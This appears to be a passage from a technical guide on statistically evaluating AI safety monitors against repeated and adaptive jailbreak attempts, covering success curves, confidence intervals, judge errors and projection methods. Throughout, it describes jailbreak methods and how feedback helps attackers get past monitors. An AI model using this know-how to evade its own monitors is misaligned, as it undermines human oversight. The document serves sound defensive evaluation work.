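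A low effective number may also reflect how the test was run more than how good the monitor is. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's outputs are, depends on the number of tries. For one of their models it was 0.2 for a single try and 0.8 for 100 tries, since with many tries variety matters more than the quality of each one. An evaluator who generates attempts with settings tuned for single-attempt success can therefore underestimate S(100). Evaluators can avoid this by measuring S(n) separately at a few settings.

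### Where else the attacker could look

Physicists call their version of the problem the look-elsewhere effect. To find a new particle of unknown mass, they scan a range of masses for an unexpected bump in the data. The local p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce such a bump at one particular mass, and the global p-value is the probability that it would produce one anywhere in the range. The trial factor is the global p-value divided by the local one. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) gives the Higgs boson as an example. The ATLAS experiment had a local p-value of 1.7 in a billion and a global p-value of 1.7 in ten million, so the trial factor was about 100.

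The trial factor stays near 100 however many masses a physicist tests within the range, because neighbouring masses use almost the same data. It depends roughly on the width of the range divided by the width of the bump. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, estimate the effective number of separate regions from about 100 simulations instead of the ten million or so that direct counting would take. Their example has 5.6 regions, and their formula gives a trial factor of about 22 for a three-sigma bump and 36 for a much rarer five-sigma one. As in genetics, the correction depends on how extreme the result is.

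Their shortcut works because theory describes how the test statistic fluctuates when there is no particle, but no such theory exists for a monitor's scores. Grosso and colleagues note that many searches based on machine learning have the same problem, and that the reliable solution is to run the complete analysis many times on simulated data without a signal. For a monitor, the equivalent is to make n attempts on each of many scenarios and count the scenarios with at least one miss.

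Grosso and colleagues also insist that a physicist who reports a global p-value must say what "elsewhere" means. A student may mean one mass range, while a laboratory director may mean every search at every experiment. For a monitor, "elsewhere" is the set of goals that the attacker would accept. The averages above describe an attacker who uses every attempt on one goal. An attacker who would accept any of the 100 goals could try each one once and be certain to get past monitor B. In the test with 50 scenarios, two attempts at every goal would succeed at least once 66% of the time, compared with 20% for 100 attempts at one goal.

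An evaluator should therefore report S(n) for whichever of these attackers the threat model describes, or for both. An attacker who wants to break into a particular company can't switch targets, but one who wants to make money from ransomware can. Spread between scenarios offers little protection against an attacker who can switch.

### How uncertain the estimate is

A small uncertainty in the miss rate m can produce a large uncertainty in S(n). The Clopper-Pearson interval is the standard exact confidence interval for a proportion. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) uses it to show how imprecise results from small test sets are. For example, 75 successful attacks out of 150 give a 95% interval of 42% to 58%. The paper also finds that commonly used sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. The problem is worse for a good monitor. If it misses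 one of 100 independent attempts, the 95% interval for m is 0.03% to 5.4%, so under the independence formula S(100) could be anywhere from 2.5% to 99.6%.

When a test includes several attempts per scenario, this method gives an interval that is too narrow, because the attempts aren't independent draws from everything an attacker might try. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one. In the test with 50 scenarios, the naive standard error of the miss rate is 0.14 percentage points and the clustered one is 0.48.

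The simplest way to estimate the uncertainty in S(n) itself is to resample scenarios, a form of bootstrap. The evaluator draws 50 scenarios at random from the original 50, allowing repeats and keeping all 100 attempts for each one drawn. They compute S(n) for the new set, repeat this a few thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how language models use long-term memory, resamples whole prompts in this way because answers to the same prompt aren't independent.

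In the example, this gives an interval of roughly 2% to 12% for S(10) and 10% to 32% for S(100). Much of the uncertainty comes from two scenarios with 17 misses each, out of 50 in total. About 13% of the resampled sets contain neither scenario. An evaluator whose test happened to omit such scenarios would have reported a detection rate of about 99.7%.

More attempts on the same scenarios would hardly reduce the standard error. Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part that comes from which questions are in the test and a part that comes from random variation in the answers. Repeating questions reduces only the second part. For the miss rate in the example, even unlimited attempts per scenario would reduce the standard error by only about 4%, while doubling the number of scenarios would reduce it by 29%. Some repetition is still necessary, because the estimator only works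 when n is at most G. But once G is well above n, the evaluator should spend the rest of the budget on new scenarios.

### When the monitor misses nothing

S(n) can be high even when a monitor misses nothing in testing. Suppose a monitor flags all of 200 independent attempts. The upper limit for m at 95% confidence is the miss rate that would produce this result 5% of the time. Solving (1 − m)^200 = 0.05 gives a limit of about 1.5%. At that miss rate, the monitor would also have only a 5% chance of flagging all of the next 200 attempts, so S(200) could be as high as 95%.

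For any N, a test of N attempts with no misses can't rule out a 95% chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in the next N. This is the worst case consistent with the data. The likely value is lower, about 50% if all miss rates were considered equally likely before the test. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker's chance of success over n attempts is at most 5%, an evaluator needs about 58 × n independent attempts without a miss, or nearly 11,700 for n = 200.

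The rule of three puts the upper limit for m at about 3/N. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the exact version to public sets of harmful prompts. If a system gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper limit is 0.57%. For 2,100 prompts, the largest set the paper reviews, it is 0.14%. Even a limit of 0.14% would allow an S(100) of up to 13%. The paper also calculates that if the true rate of harmful answers is 0.1%, a set of 313 prompts will produce none of them 73% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes almost 3,000 prompts.

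Resampling fails when the data contain no misses, because every resampled set also contains none and the interval shrinks to just zero. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, reports the result as degenerate instead of giving an interval for a Claude model that resisted every attack. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, states that a zero-width interval is "not evidence of zero population uncertainty."

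The evaluator should use the exact formula instead, and set N to the number of scenarios unless there is good reason to think that misses are spread evenly across them. Suppose a monitor flags all 100 attempts in each of 50 scenarios. Treating these as 5,000 independent attempts gives an upper limit of 0.06% for m. But the monitor might behave like monitor B and miss every attempt in a few scenarios, and the test sampled only 50. With N = 50, the limit is 5.8%, almost 100 times higher.

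All of these calculations require a count, which published results often omit. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported 0% without a denominator or a rounding rule doesn't establish that no events occurred. Four misses in 1,000 attempts, for example, round to 0%. The developers it examined also counted different things. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task, while an Anthropic result was a count of tasks, each tried 30 times.

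### When the judge makes mistakes

An unflagged attempt isn't always a success for the attacker, because the model may have refused or given a useless answer. Evaluators therefore need a judge, often another language model, to decide whether each unflagged answer was harmful. The judge's errors also affect the success curve.

Wrongly counting a harmless answer as a success is particularly damaging because these errors accumulate over repeated attempts, just as misses do. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that makes this mistake on 1% of unsuccessful answers would report a success for 39.5% of goals over 50 attempts, even if no attack had worked. Their calculation assumes independent errors. If the judge tends to misread answers to certain requests, the errors will be concentrated there and fewer goals will be affected.

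When successes are rare, overlooking some of them distorts the estimate less than counting some failures as successes. Suppose that 0.1% of attempts succeed, that the monitor flags none of the unsuccessful ones, and that the judge recognises 90% of successes but also counts 1% of failures as successes. The measured success rate will be about 1.09%, roughly eleven times the true rate, and S(100) will appear to be 67% when it is really 9.5%. If the judge still overlooked a tenth of the successes but never counted a failure as a success, S(100) would appear to be 8.6%, close to the true value.

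In a test of 5,000 attempts, this judge would report about 54 successes, of which only four or five would be real. A person can read 54 answers in an afternoon, so an evaluator should check every reported success by hand. The evaluator can also estimate how many real successes the judge rejected by reading a random sample of the rejected answers, although a small sample is of little use if successes are rare.

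Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can affect the measured success rate. They sent 50 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2, an older open-weight model. With one answer per request, the success rate was zero under all three of their judges. With 100 answers per request, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% under a judge that counted any answer without a refusal phrase, 80% under a trained classifier, and 50% under a language model with detailed instructions. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%. The experiment tests a model's refusals and includes no monitor, but it shows that a success rate of zero on single attempts can become high over 100 attempts.

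### Different attempts, different ranking

How an evaluator sets up the attempts can determine which attack looks more dangerous. In experiments published in October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested two known jailbreak methods on Vicuna, another open-weight model. One, DeepInception, puts a request into a fictional story, and the other repeatedly rewrites the request. Under the original settings, rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%. After the researchers changed the settings, rewriting succeeded on 16% and DeepInception on 66%.

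The change was meant to allow each method at most five answers per request. DeepInception went from one answer to five, and rewriting went from five separate searches of up to five rounds each to one such search. The change to rewriting altered the structure of the search as well as the number of answers, because each round builds on the previous one and a single search has only one starting point. Nguyen and colleagues say their experiment can't separate the two effects. They also ran each procedure only once, so the variation between runs is unknown, though a reversal this large on 50 requests is unlikely to be due to sampling error alone.

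The reversal is less puzzling if trials are counted the way *Cortex* counts them. It treats an adaptive attack with several steps as one trial with its own budget, not as a series of independent attempts. By that rule, a whole rewriting search counts as one trial, and so does a single DeepInception answer.

| Trials per request | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 16% |
| 5 | 66% | 64% |

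DeepInception succeeds more often than rewriting when each gets one trial and about as often when each gets five, so the ranking doesn't reverse. Rewriting gains about as much from extra searches as the independence formula predicts, since five independent searches with a 16% chance each would succeed 58% of the time. But a rewriting search can use five answers, while a DeepInception trial uses one. With at most five answers each, DeepInception leads by 50 percentage points. The right comparison depends on what limits the attacker. If each answer risks a flag, the evaluator should compare the methods at equal numbers of answers.

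## Projecting from the attempts tested to larger numbers

The unbiased estimator works only up to the number of attempts made on each scenario. An evaluator who made 100 attempts per scenario and wants to estimate S(1,000) has to assume how the curve continues. Most research on extending the curve has studied language models without a separate monitor, and has counted an attempt as a success when a judge rated the model's answer as harmful. The mathematics is the same for a monitor if m is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but the numbers from these studies may not apply to monitors.

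### Why the average curve flattens

In any one scenario, the chance that every attempt fails, (1 − m)^n, falls exponentially as n grows. The average of this chance over many scenarios usually falls far more slowly. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) modelled the share of problems that a language model solves within k tries, and found that the negative logarithm of this share is roughly a power of k. When most problems are solved, the unsolved share therefore approximately follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in tries divides it by about the same number.

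Exponentials can add up to a power law. Suppose, for example, that half of all scenarios have a success rate of 10%, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on without end. The table gives the chance that every attempt fails.

| Attempts | Where m = 10% | Where m = 1% | Where m = 0.1% | Average over all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 65% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 33% |
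| 1,000 | about 0 | 0.004% | 37% | 16% |
| 10,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.005% | 8% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts eliminates one more group of scenarios' contribution to the average and barely changes the contribution of the harder ones, so the average halves each time. The average therefore follows a power law with an exponent of about 0.3, since 10^(−0.3) is about one half.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves when the average chance that all n attempts fail follows a power law. For large n, this average falls as n^(−a) if the density of success rates m near zero is proportional to m^(a−1). This condition is equivalent to the share of scenarios with a success rate below x being proportional to x^a when x is small. Under mild assumptions, the converse also holds. The average falls this way because the scenarios where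 all n attempts fail are mostly those with m below about 1/n, and their share is proportional to (1/n)^a.

If no scenario has a success rate near zero, the average success rate does not follow a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues use this to explain an exception in earlier data on 159 harmful requests. Attacks on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, succeeded on every request within the sampling budget, and the average success rate rose faster than a power law.

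The curve at large n therefore depends on the scenarios where attacks almost never succeed, which are the ones a test measures least well. With 100 attempts, a scenario with m = 0.1% shows no successes 90% of the time, and one with m = 0.001% shows none 99.9% of the time. Adding scenarios doesn't fully solve this. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) shows that even with an enormous number of scenarios, the error in the estimated distribution of rates shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts on each scenario.

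### Fitting a Beta distribution

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fill the gap with an assumption about the shape. Their method, SABER, takes the success rates to follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its density is proportional to m^(a−1) × (1 − m)^(b−1) and its mean is a / (a + b). Near zero, the density behaves like m^(a−1), so the condition for a power law holds. With Γ for the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, the average chance of failure is

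1 − S(n) = Γ(a + b) Γ(b + n) / (Γ(b) Γ(a + b + n)),

which for large n is close to a constant times n^(−a). The procedure has three steps.

1. Make G attempts on each scenario and count the successes, H.
2. Find the a and b that make these counts most probable. If m follows a Beta distribution, H follows a beta-binomial one, and the probability of H successes is C(G, H) × B(H + a, G − H + b) / B(a, b), where B is the beta function. Multiply these probabilities over all scenarios and let an optimiser search for the maximum.
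3. Project from the measured S(G) with S(n) = 1 − (1 − S(G)) × (G/n)^a.

The second step uses counts because measured rates are noisy. In the third step, b cancels because the unknown constant in the power law is the same at G and n.

For the earlier test with 50 scenarios, where S(100) was 20%, the best fit is about a = 0.087 and b = 8.6, which gives a projected S(1,000) of about 35%. The independence formula, using the average miss rate of 1%, gives over 99.99%.

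Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using every combination of three kinds of attack, two models and two judges, 12 in all. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true curve, then predicted S(1,000) from 100 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for putting each measured rate m straight into 1 − (1 − m)^n.

This is a good result, but a strong monitor would be a harder test. The true S(1,000) was at least 72% in every combination and above 97% in half of them, which limits how far off a prediction is likely to be. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, the worst by six percentage points, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge the tendency to underestimate. The Beta distribution also failed or only marginally passed a goodness-of-fit test in three combinations.

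A simpler alternative is to plot the measured curve on logarithmic scales and extend it with a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that such lines often predict success rates above 100%. The points on the curve come from the same attempts and differ in precision, but ordinary regression treats them as independent and equally precise. The slope may also change as the number of attempts grows. For example, if the chance of failure after n attempts is 0.9/n^0.5 + 0.1/n^0.1, the first term is larger at small n and the second at large n. A line through the values at one and ten attempts would predict a 1.8% chance of failure at 10,000 attempts, but the true chance is 4.9%.

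Kazdan and colleagues also fit a beta-binomial, but they distribute the attempts unevenly. They give each new attempt to the scenario with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. This allocation helps most when a few scenarios are very hard and many are easy. Against a good monitor, where most scenarios have no successes, it would spread most attempts evenly over those scenarios.

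The fit needs few attempts per scenario. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) illustrates this with coins of unknown bias, each flipped twice. If a quarter of the coins show two heads, a quarter show two tails and the rest show one of each, then nearly all the coins must be close to fair, even though two flips are far too few to estimate any one coin's bias well. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated a most precisely with ten attempts on each of 1,000 scenarios. The average success rate in that simulation was about 9%. At 1%, ten attempts would produce no successes in most scenarios, so an evaluator testing a good monitor should make more attempts per scenario.

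### How much depends on the exponent

Small differences in *a* produce very different projections. All rows in this table start from S(100) = 20%, and the last column gives the value of n found by solving the projection formula.

| a | S(1,000) | S(10,000) | Attempts for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36% | 49.5% | about 11,000 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 80% | about 480 |
| 1 | 92% | 99% | 160 |

When *a* is larger, growth is faster because fewer scenarios have success rates near zero. Feng and colleagues mistakenly state the reverse in one passage, but their formulas are clear. Their fitted values of *a* range from 0.15 to 1.44, so this table covers a realistic spread.

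The exponent also explains why one attack can overtake another. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that generates suffixes for the prompt succeeded more often on the first attempt than one that randomly scrambles letters. But the fitted exponent a was 0.16 for the suffix attack and 0.37 for scrambling, and by 15 attempts scrambling succeeded more often. An evaluator who had kept only the attack with the best single-attempt rate would have dropped the one that was more dangerous over repeated attempts.

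Feng and colleagues derive a confidence interval for the projection from the standard error of a. In the test with 50 scenarios, the standard error is about 0.035, so the 95% interval for a is about 0.02 to 0.16, which gives an interval for S(1,000) of 23% to 44%. The interval for S(1,000) is too narrow because it treats S(100) as exactly 20%, although resampling the scenarios gave a range of 10% to 32%. An evaluator can include both sources of uncertainty by repeating the procedure, including the fit, on each resampled set of scenarios.

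### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

The Beta projection describes an attacker who keeps trying the same goal, and at large n the result depends on the scenarios where attacks succeed least often. An attacker with 100,000 different prompts for one goal benefits from whichever prompt works best, so forecasting that attacker's success requires the upper end of the distribution of success rates.

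Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima such as the highest flood in a century. For each tested prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer is harmful. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises, so they fit a line to the ten points and extend it to higher scores.

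The logarithm of the highest p therefore shrinks in magnitude by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the best of 100 prompts succeeds 0.1% of the time and the best of 1,000 succeeds 1% of the time, the base-10 logarithms are −3 and −2, so the factor is two thirds. The forecast is then 10^(−1.33), or 4.6%, for the best of 10,000 prompts and 10^(−0.89), or 13%, for the best of 100,000.

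They tested this on prompts that asked Claude models for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the other forecasts must have been much further off.

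The forecast was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all of the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous because they can make a developer think a system is safe to release. A method that overestimates about two-thirds of the time is therefore preferable here, even though it is biased.

A line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which prompts happened to be in the test. Jones and colleagues also projected across at most three orders of magnitude, with test and deployment prompts from the same source. They suggest that the method could extend to billions of requests but couldn't check that.

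If the monitor is deterministic and reads only the prompt, each p is 0 or 1, so there is nothing to extrapolate with this method. An evaluator could instead try extrapolating the monitor's lowest scores on harmful prompts towards the threshold, but would need to verify that those scores have a regular tail.

### Estimating rare outputs with fewer samples

Extreme-value forecasts require a success probability for every tested prompt, and measuring small probabilities directly takes many samples. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples, a set of 500 samples will contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

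Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They draw samples from an altered, less safe version of the model and then correct for the alteration. If x₁ to x_k are the sampled answers, the estimate is

m ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, p is the probability of that answer under the real model, and q is its probability under the altered one. Suppose that the altered model gives harmful answers 10% of the time and that each is 1,000 times less likely under the real model. Then 500 samples contain about 50 harmful answers, each counts as 0.001, and the estimate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000.

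Angell and colleagues make the altered model by taking the difference between the real model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples and adding it to the activations as the model writes. They can also blend the altered model's word probabilities with the original's, or return to the original after the first few words. An automatic search picks the combination that should give the least noisy estimate. The altered model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the real one can. If it hardly ever produces some of them, a sample of practical size will probably contain none of those answers, and the estimate will be too low.

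The results matched those of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. To show why such estimates matter, Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. They compared one answer per request, built by choosing the most probable word at each step, with 10,000 answers sampled at random.

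| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one output | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on one output but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000. Some of the successes counted in the second column could be the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly rated one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful would report a success on 63% of requests after 10,000 outputs, even if there were none, according to Nguyen and colleagues' formula for repeated false positives. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that this judge errs less often, since an error rate above about one in 50,000 would by itself have produced more than that model's 17.9%. If the judge errs about as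 rarely on the other models' answers, most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is real.

A precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to other wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 plain rewordings of each request, with no attempt to make them more effective. For one request, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. They then used 30% of all the rewordings to predict the highest probability among the remaining 70%, with good results. But the split was random, so rewordings of the same request were presumably in both groups, which makes the prediction easier than it would be for new requests.

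Importance sampling needs access to the model's weights, so it suits developers better than outside evaluators. The formula allows other definitions of h, so a developer could also use it to test a model and its monitor together, by setting h to 1 only for answers that are harmful and that the monitor fails to flag.

### Where projection fails

The power law may be wrong. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, added random noise to 400 harmful requests and measured how often small open-weight models answered them. If the exponent were constant, the slope of the curve on logarithmic scales would level off, but it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. Biroli instead assumes that success rates follow a log-normal distribution, which has fewer scenarios with success rates very close to zero than a Beta distribution, so the chance of failure falls more and more steeply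 on those scales.

In projections from 100 noisy versions of each request to 10,000, Biroli's model was typically off by a factor of 1.2 in the chance of failure. The Beta fit was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9 on the two models tested. The main judge was poor. In a human audit of one model's answers, only 14% of those the judge had labelled unsafe were harmful, but the methods ranked the same with a stricter judge. If success rates are closer to log-normal, Beta projections will understate an attacker's success at large n, which would fit the underestimates Feng and colleagues report.

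More attempts on the same scenarios can't show which curve is right, because the hardest scenario in a finite test set eventually determines the average chance of failure. Once n is well above 1/m for that scenario, attacks have succeeded on all the others and the average drops exponentially. Biroli saw this begin at only about 100 attempts on one model, even with 400 requests. For example, a test set of 30 scenarios from the population in the first example might have 16 with a success rate of 10%, eight with 1%, four with 0.1% and two with 0.01%. At 100,000 attempts, the average chance of failure is 0.0003% in this test set but 4% in the population, which includes harder scenarios that the test left out.

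Some scenarios may also be impossible for the attacker. A Beta distribution assumes that every scenario has a success rate above zero, so its projection always approaches 100% as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues offer a variant in which a fixed share of scenarios has a success rate of exactly zero, so the curve levels off below 100%. In the test with 50 scenarios, 40 had no misses. If the monitor can never miss in those 40, S(n) stays at about 20% for any number of attempts, whereas the Beta fit projects 64% at a million attempts, and the data are compatible with both.

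Ecologists face a similar problem when they use a sample of animals to predict how many new species a larger sample would contain. A scenario without a success resembles a species that nobody has seen yet. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015) proved in *Estimating the number of unseen species* that, without assuming a distribution, one can use n samples to predict accurately for up to about n log n new ones, and that no method can do better. Making n 1,000 times larger adds only about 7 to log n. A projection from 100 attempts to 10,000 therefore depends largely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

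All of these methods also assume that future attempts resemble the tested ones. For GPT-4.1-mini and one judge, the fitted a was 0.15, 0.31 or 0.72 depending on the attack. If S(100) is 20%, S(1,000) would be 43% with the lowest value and 85% with the highest. The starting point also changes with the attack, as it did for Kramár and colleagues' probe. A confidence interval from one set of attacks doesn't account for kinds of attack missing from that set. It also doesn't cover an adaptive attacker, whose success rate changes from one attempt to the next. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such attacks.

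For a monitored system, the evaluator should fit the curve to attempts on the complete system and count a success only when the answer is harmful and the monitor doesn't flag it. Multiplying the model's rate of harmful answers by the monitor's miss rate isn't a safe substitute. If the model gives a harmful answer on 5% of attempts and the monitor misses 1% of those answers, the product is 0.05%, but this average hides any scenarios where both rates are high. An exponent fitted to the model alone also doesn't show how the monitor's misses are spread.

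The evaluator can also test the fit by fitting it to only ten of the 100 attempts in each scenario and comparing the predicted S(100) with the measured value. Feng and colleagues predicted S(50) from ten attempts and in one case were off by only 0.25 percentage points. A fit that fails this test is useless for projecting to 1,000 attempts, and even one that passes may be wrong at 1,000 if the exponent changes as attempts increase.

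## Testing attackers who learn from the monitor's answers

The estimates and projections so far describe a static attacker, who fixes every attempt in advance. An adaptive attacker chooses each attempt based on what earlier ones revealed. Ten adaptive attempts can be far more effective than ten static ones, so an attempt budget means little unless the evaluator also states what the attacker can learn from each of the monitor's answers.

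A guessing game shows how much feedback can help an attacker. Someone picks a whole number from 1 to 1,023, and a player gets ten guesses. If the player learns only that a guess is wrong, each guess eliminates one number and the player wins about 1% of the time. If the player also learns whether the guess was too high or too low, they can halve the remaining range each time and always win within the same ten guesses.

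### When learning gains nothing

An attacker gains nothing by waiting for the monitor's answer before choosing the next attempt if every attempt either succeeds or draws a flag, all flags look alike, and the attacker stops at the first success. Until then, the attacker sees only identical flags, so it could choose the whole sequence of attempts in advance.

To see why, we can write the attacker's plan as a decision tree, as *Identifying Approximate Minimizers under Stochastic Uncertainty* (Al-Thani and Nagarajan, 2025) does for a related search problem. Each node is an attempt, and each branch leaving it is a possible answer, which under these conditions is either success or flag. The search ends at a success, so only a flag leads to another attempt. The plan is therefore a fixed list of attempts, a₁ to aₙ, each made only if all the earlier ones were flagged. A static attacker who works through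 this list until something succeeds sends the same attempts as the adaptive attacker and stops at the same point, so S(n) is the same for both.

The argument doesn't assume that attempts are independent. It holds even if the monitor becomes stricter after each flag, because the monitor receives the same attempts in the same order. An attacker who makes random choices could make them all beforehand, which amounts to picking one of several fixed lists of attempts at random. The best of those lists does at least as well as the random pick.

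Attackers may still learn something from a flag. After three flags on one style of request, they might conclude that the monitor recognises the style and try another. But they could have foreseen this and put the new style fourth on the list from the start.

A static attacker can still be strong, because some lists of attempts are much better than others. *Guessing with a Bit of Help* (Weinberger and Shayevitz, 2018) studies the classical guessing problem, in which a player may only ask "is it this one?" and does best by guessing in order of decreasing probability. Outside knowledge improves the order. If all the possibilities are equally likely, one reliable yes-or-no hint halves the expected number of guesses, and a hint that is wrong 10% of the time can still cut it by about 40%. Attackers who know something about a monitor before they start have a similar advantage, so random draws from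 a test set will understate what they can do.

Red-teamers could in theory do just as well by writing all their attempts in advance, but few people can plan 100 attempts ahead. They will probably write better attempts if the evaluator tells them each time the monitor flags one.

### When answers carry information

The equivalence fails if an attempt can pass the monitor without ending the search. For example, the model might refuse a request that the monitor let through, or the attacker might need several unflagged answers. The attacker can then see different sequences of results before succeeding and plan a different next attempt for each.

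Cryptographers made a similar discovery about message authentication tags. In *The Power of Verification Queries in Message Authentication and Authenticated Encryption*, Bellare, Goldreich and Mityagin (2004) showed that giving an attacker several tries at a forgery is not, in general, equivalent to giving them one, although many had believed it was. The two are equivalent for schemes with strong unforgeability, in which an attacker can't even produce a new valid tag for an old message. Any new combination of message and tag that the receiver accepts then counts as a forgery, so an attacker can't learn from an acceptance without having already succeeded.

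In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues used only pass-or-flag answers to defeat language model safeguards that had survived thousands of hours of human testing. Their search raised many flags, so they recommend monitoring batches of interactions as well as single ones.

Counting the possible attempts gives a limit on how much the monitor's answers can help an attacker. Suppose the attacker can try again after either answer, pass or flag. A ten-attempt plan then has one possible first attempt, two possible second attempts, four possible third attempts, and so on, for a total of 1,023. A static attacker who submitted all 1,023 would succeed whenever the adaptive attacker does, provided that the monitor treats an attempt the same way whenever it arrives. Ten adaptive attempts can therefore do no better than 1,023 static ones, and the number game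 reaches this limit. *Interactive Submodular Set Cover* (2010) proves a similar result for a family of search problems, in which an adaptive binary search replaces a fixed plan of 2^k queries. For 30 attempts, the limit is over a billion, which is too high to be reassuring.

A monitor's score carries more information than its verdict, but it helps an attacker only if it also helps predict the scores of other attempts. Al-Thani and Nagarajan consider someone who searches several independent random values for one below a fixed threshold and can check only a limited number of them. This describes an attacker who sees the monitor's scores and needs one below the threshold. They prove that the best adaptive plan is no more likely to succeed than the best list of attempts chosen in advance, because a high score on one attempt doesn't change the odds for any other.

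Real scores aren't independent, since similar texts tend to get similar scores. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) notes that attacks on classifiers are generally stronger when the attacker sees scores instead of only labels. Explanations and differences in the wording or timing of a refusal can also help an attacker. An operator can remove some of this information by making all flags look alike, but then harmless users won't learn why the service refused them.

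### Counting a search as one trial

Adaptive attempts also need to be counted differently, because the unbiased estimator for repeated attempts treats all attempts on a scenario as interchangeable. Suppose the monitor flags a red-teamer's first 90 attempts, but the next ten all succeed because the red-teamer has found an attack that works. With G = 100 and H = 10, the estimator gives 42% for S(5). But the red-teamer's first five attempts all failed, and the attack they have now may work nearly every time.

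The evaluator should instead count the whole search as one trial, as *Cortex* does, and record how many attempts it took to succeed. S(n) is the share of searches that succeed within n attempts. If six of 20 independent searches succeed within 50 attempts, S(50) is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 54%. The interval is wide because the 20 searches provide only 20 data points, even if they include up to 1,000 attempts. If a red-teamer gives up after 30 attempts, the evaluator can't count that search as a failure at 50. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a study early, can handle these unfinished searches.

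The evaluator should also measure how often the finished attack works on new goals, because the attacker can reuse it or pass it on. Finding an attack can take far more resources than using it. If a search raises 5,000 flags and the operator bans each account at its fifth flag, the attacker needs 1,000 accounts that the operator can't link, while someone who receives the finished attack may need only one account.

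### A scale of adaptivity

NIST's 2025 classification of attacks on machine learning groups attackers by what they know. White-box attackers know the whole system, gray-box attackers know part of it, and black-box attackers know little or nothing about it and may only be able to send queries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also separates black-box attackers who see scores from those who see only the final output. For a monitor, it helps to divide this range of knowledge into five levels.

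| Level | What the evaluator should disclose | What a low success rate supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed public attacks | The source and date of the attacks, and whether the developer has already used them to improve the monitor | The monitor stops people who copy known attacks |
| Fresh attempts without feedback | Who wrote the attempts, what they knew about the monitor, and how long they had | Similar people rarely succeed with attempts they prepare blind |
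| Pass-or-flag answers | Attempts and flags per search, what testers saw after a flag, and whether they could continue after a ban | Outside users with similar skill and the same budget rarely succeed |
| Scores | Which scores testers saw, how precise they were, and the number of queries | The monitor withstands attackers who can see how close they came, which leaves some margin against those who can't |
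| Full knowledge of the monitor | Whether testers had its design, instructions, weights and training data, and how much time and computing power they used | Attackers with the same resources rarely succeed, even after a leak |

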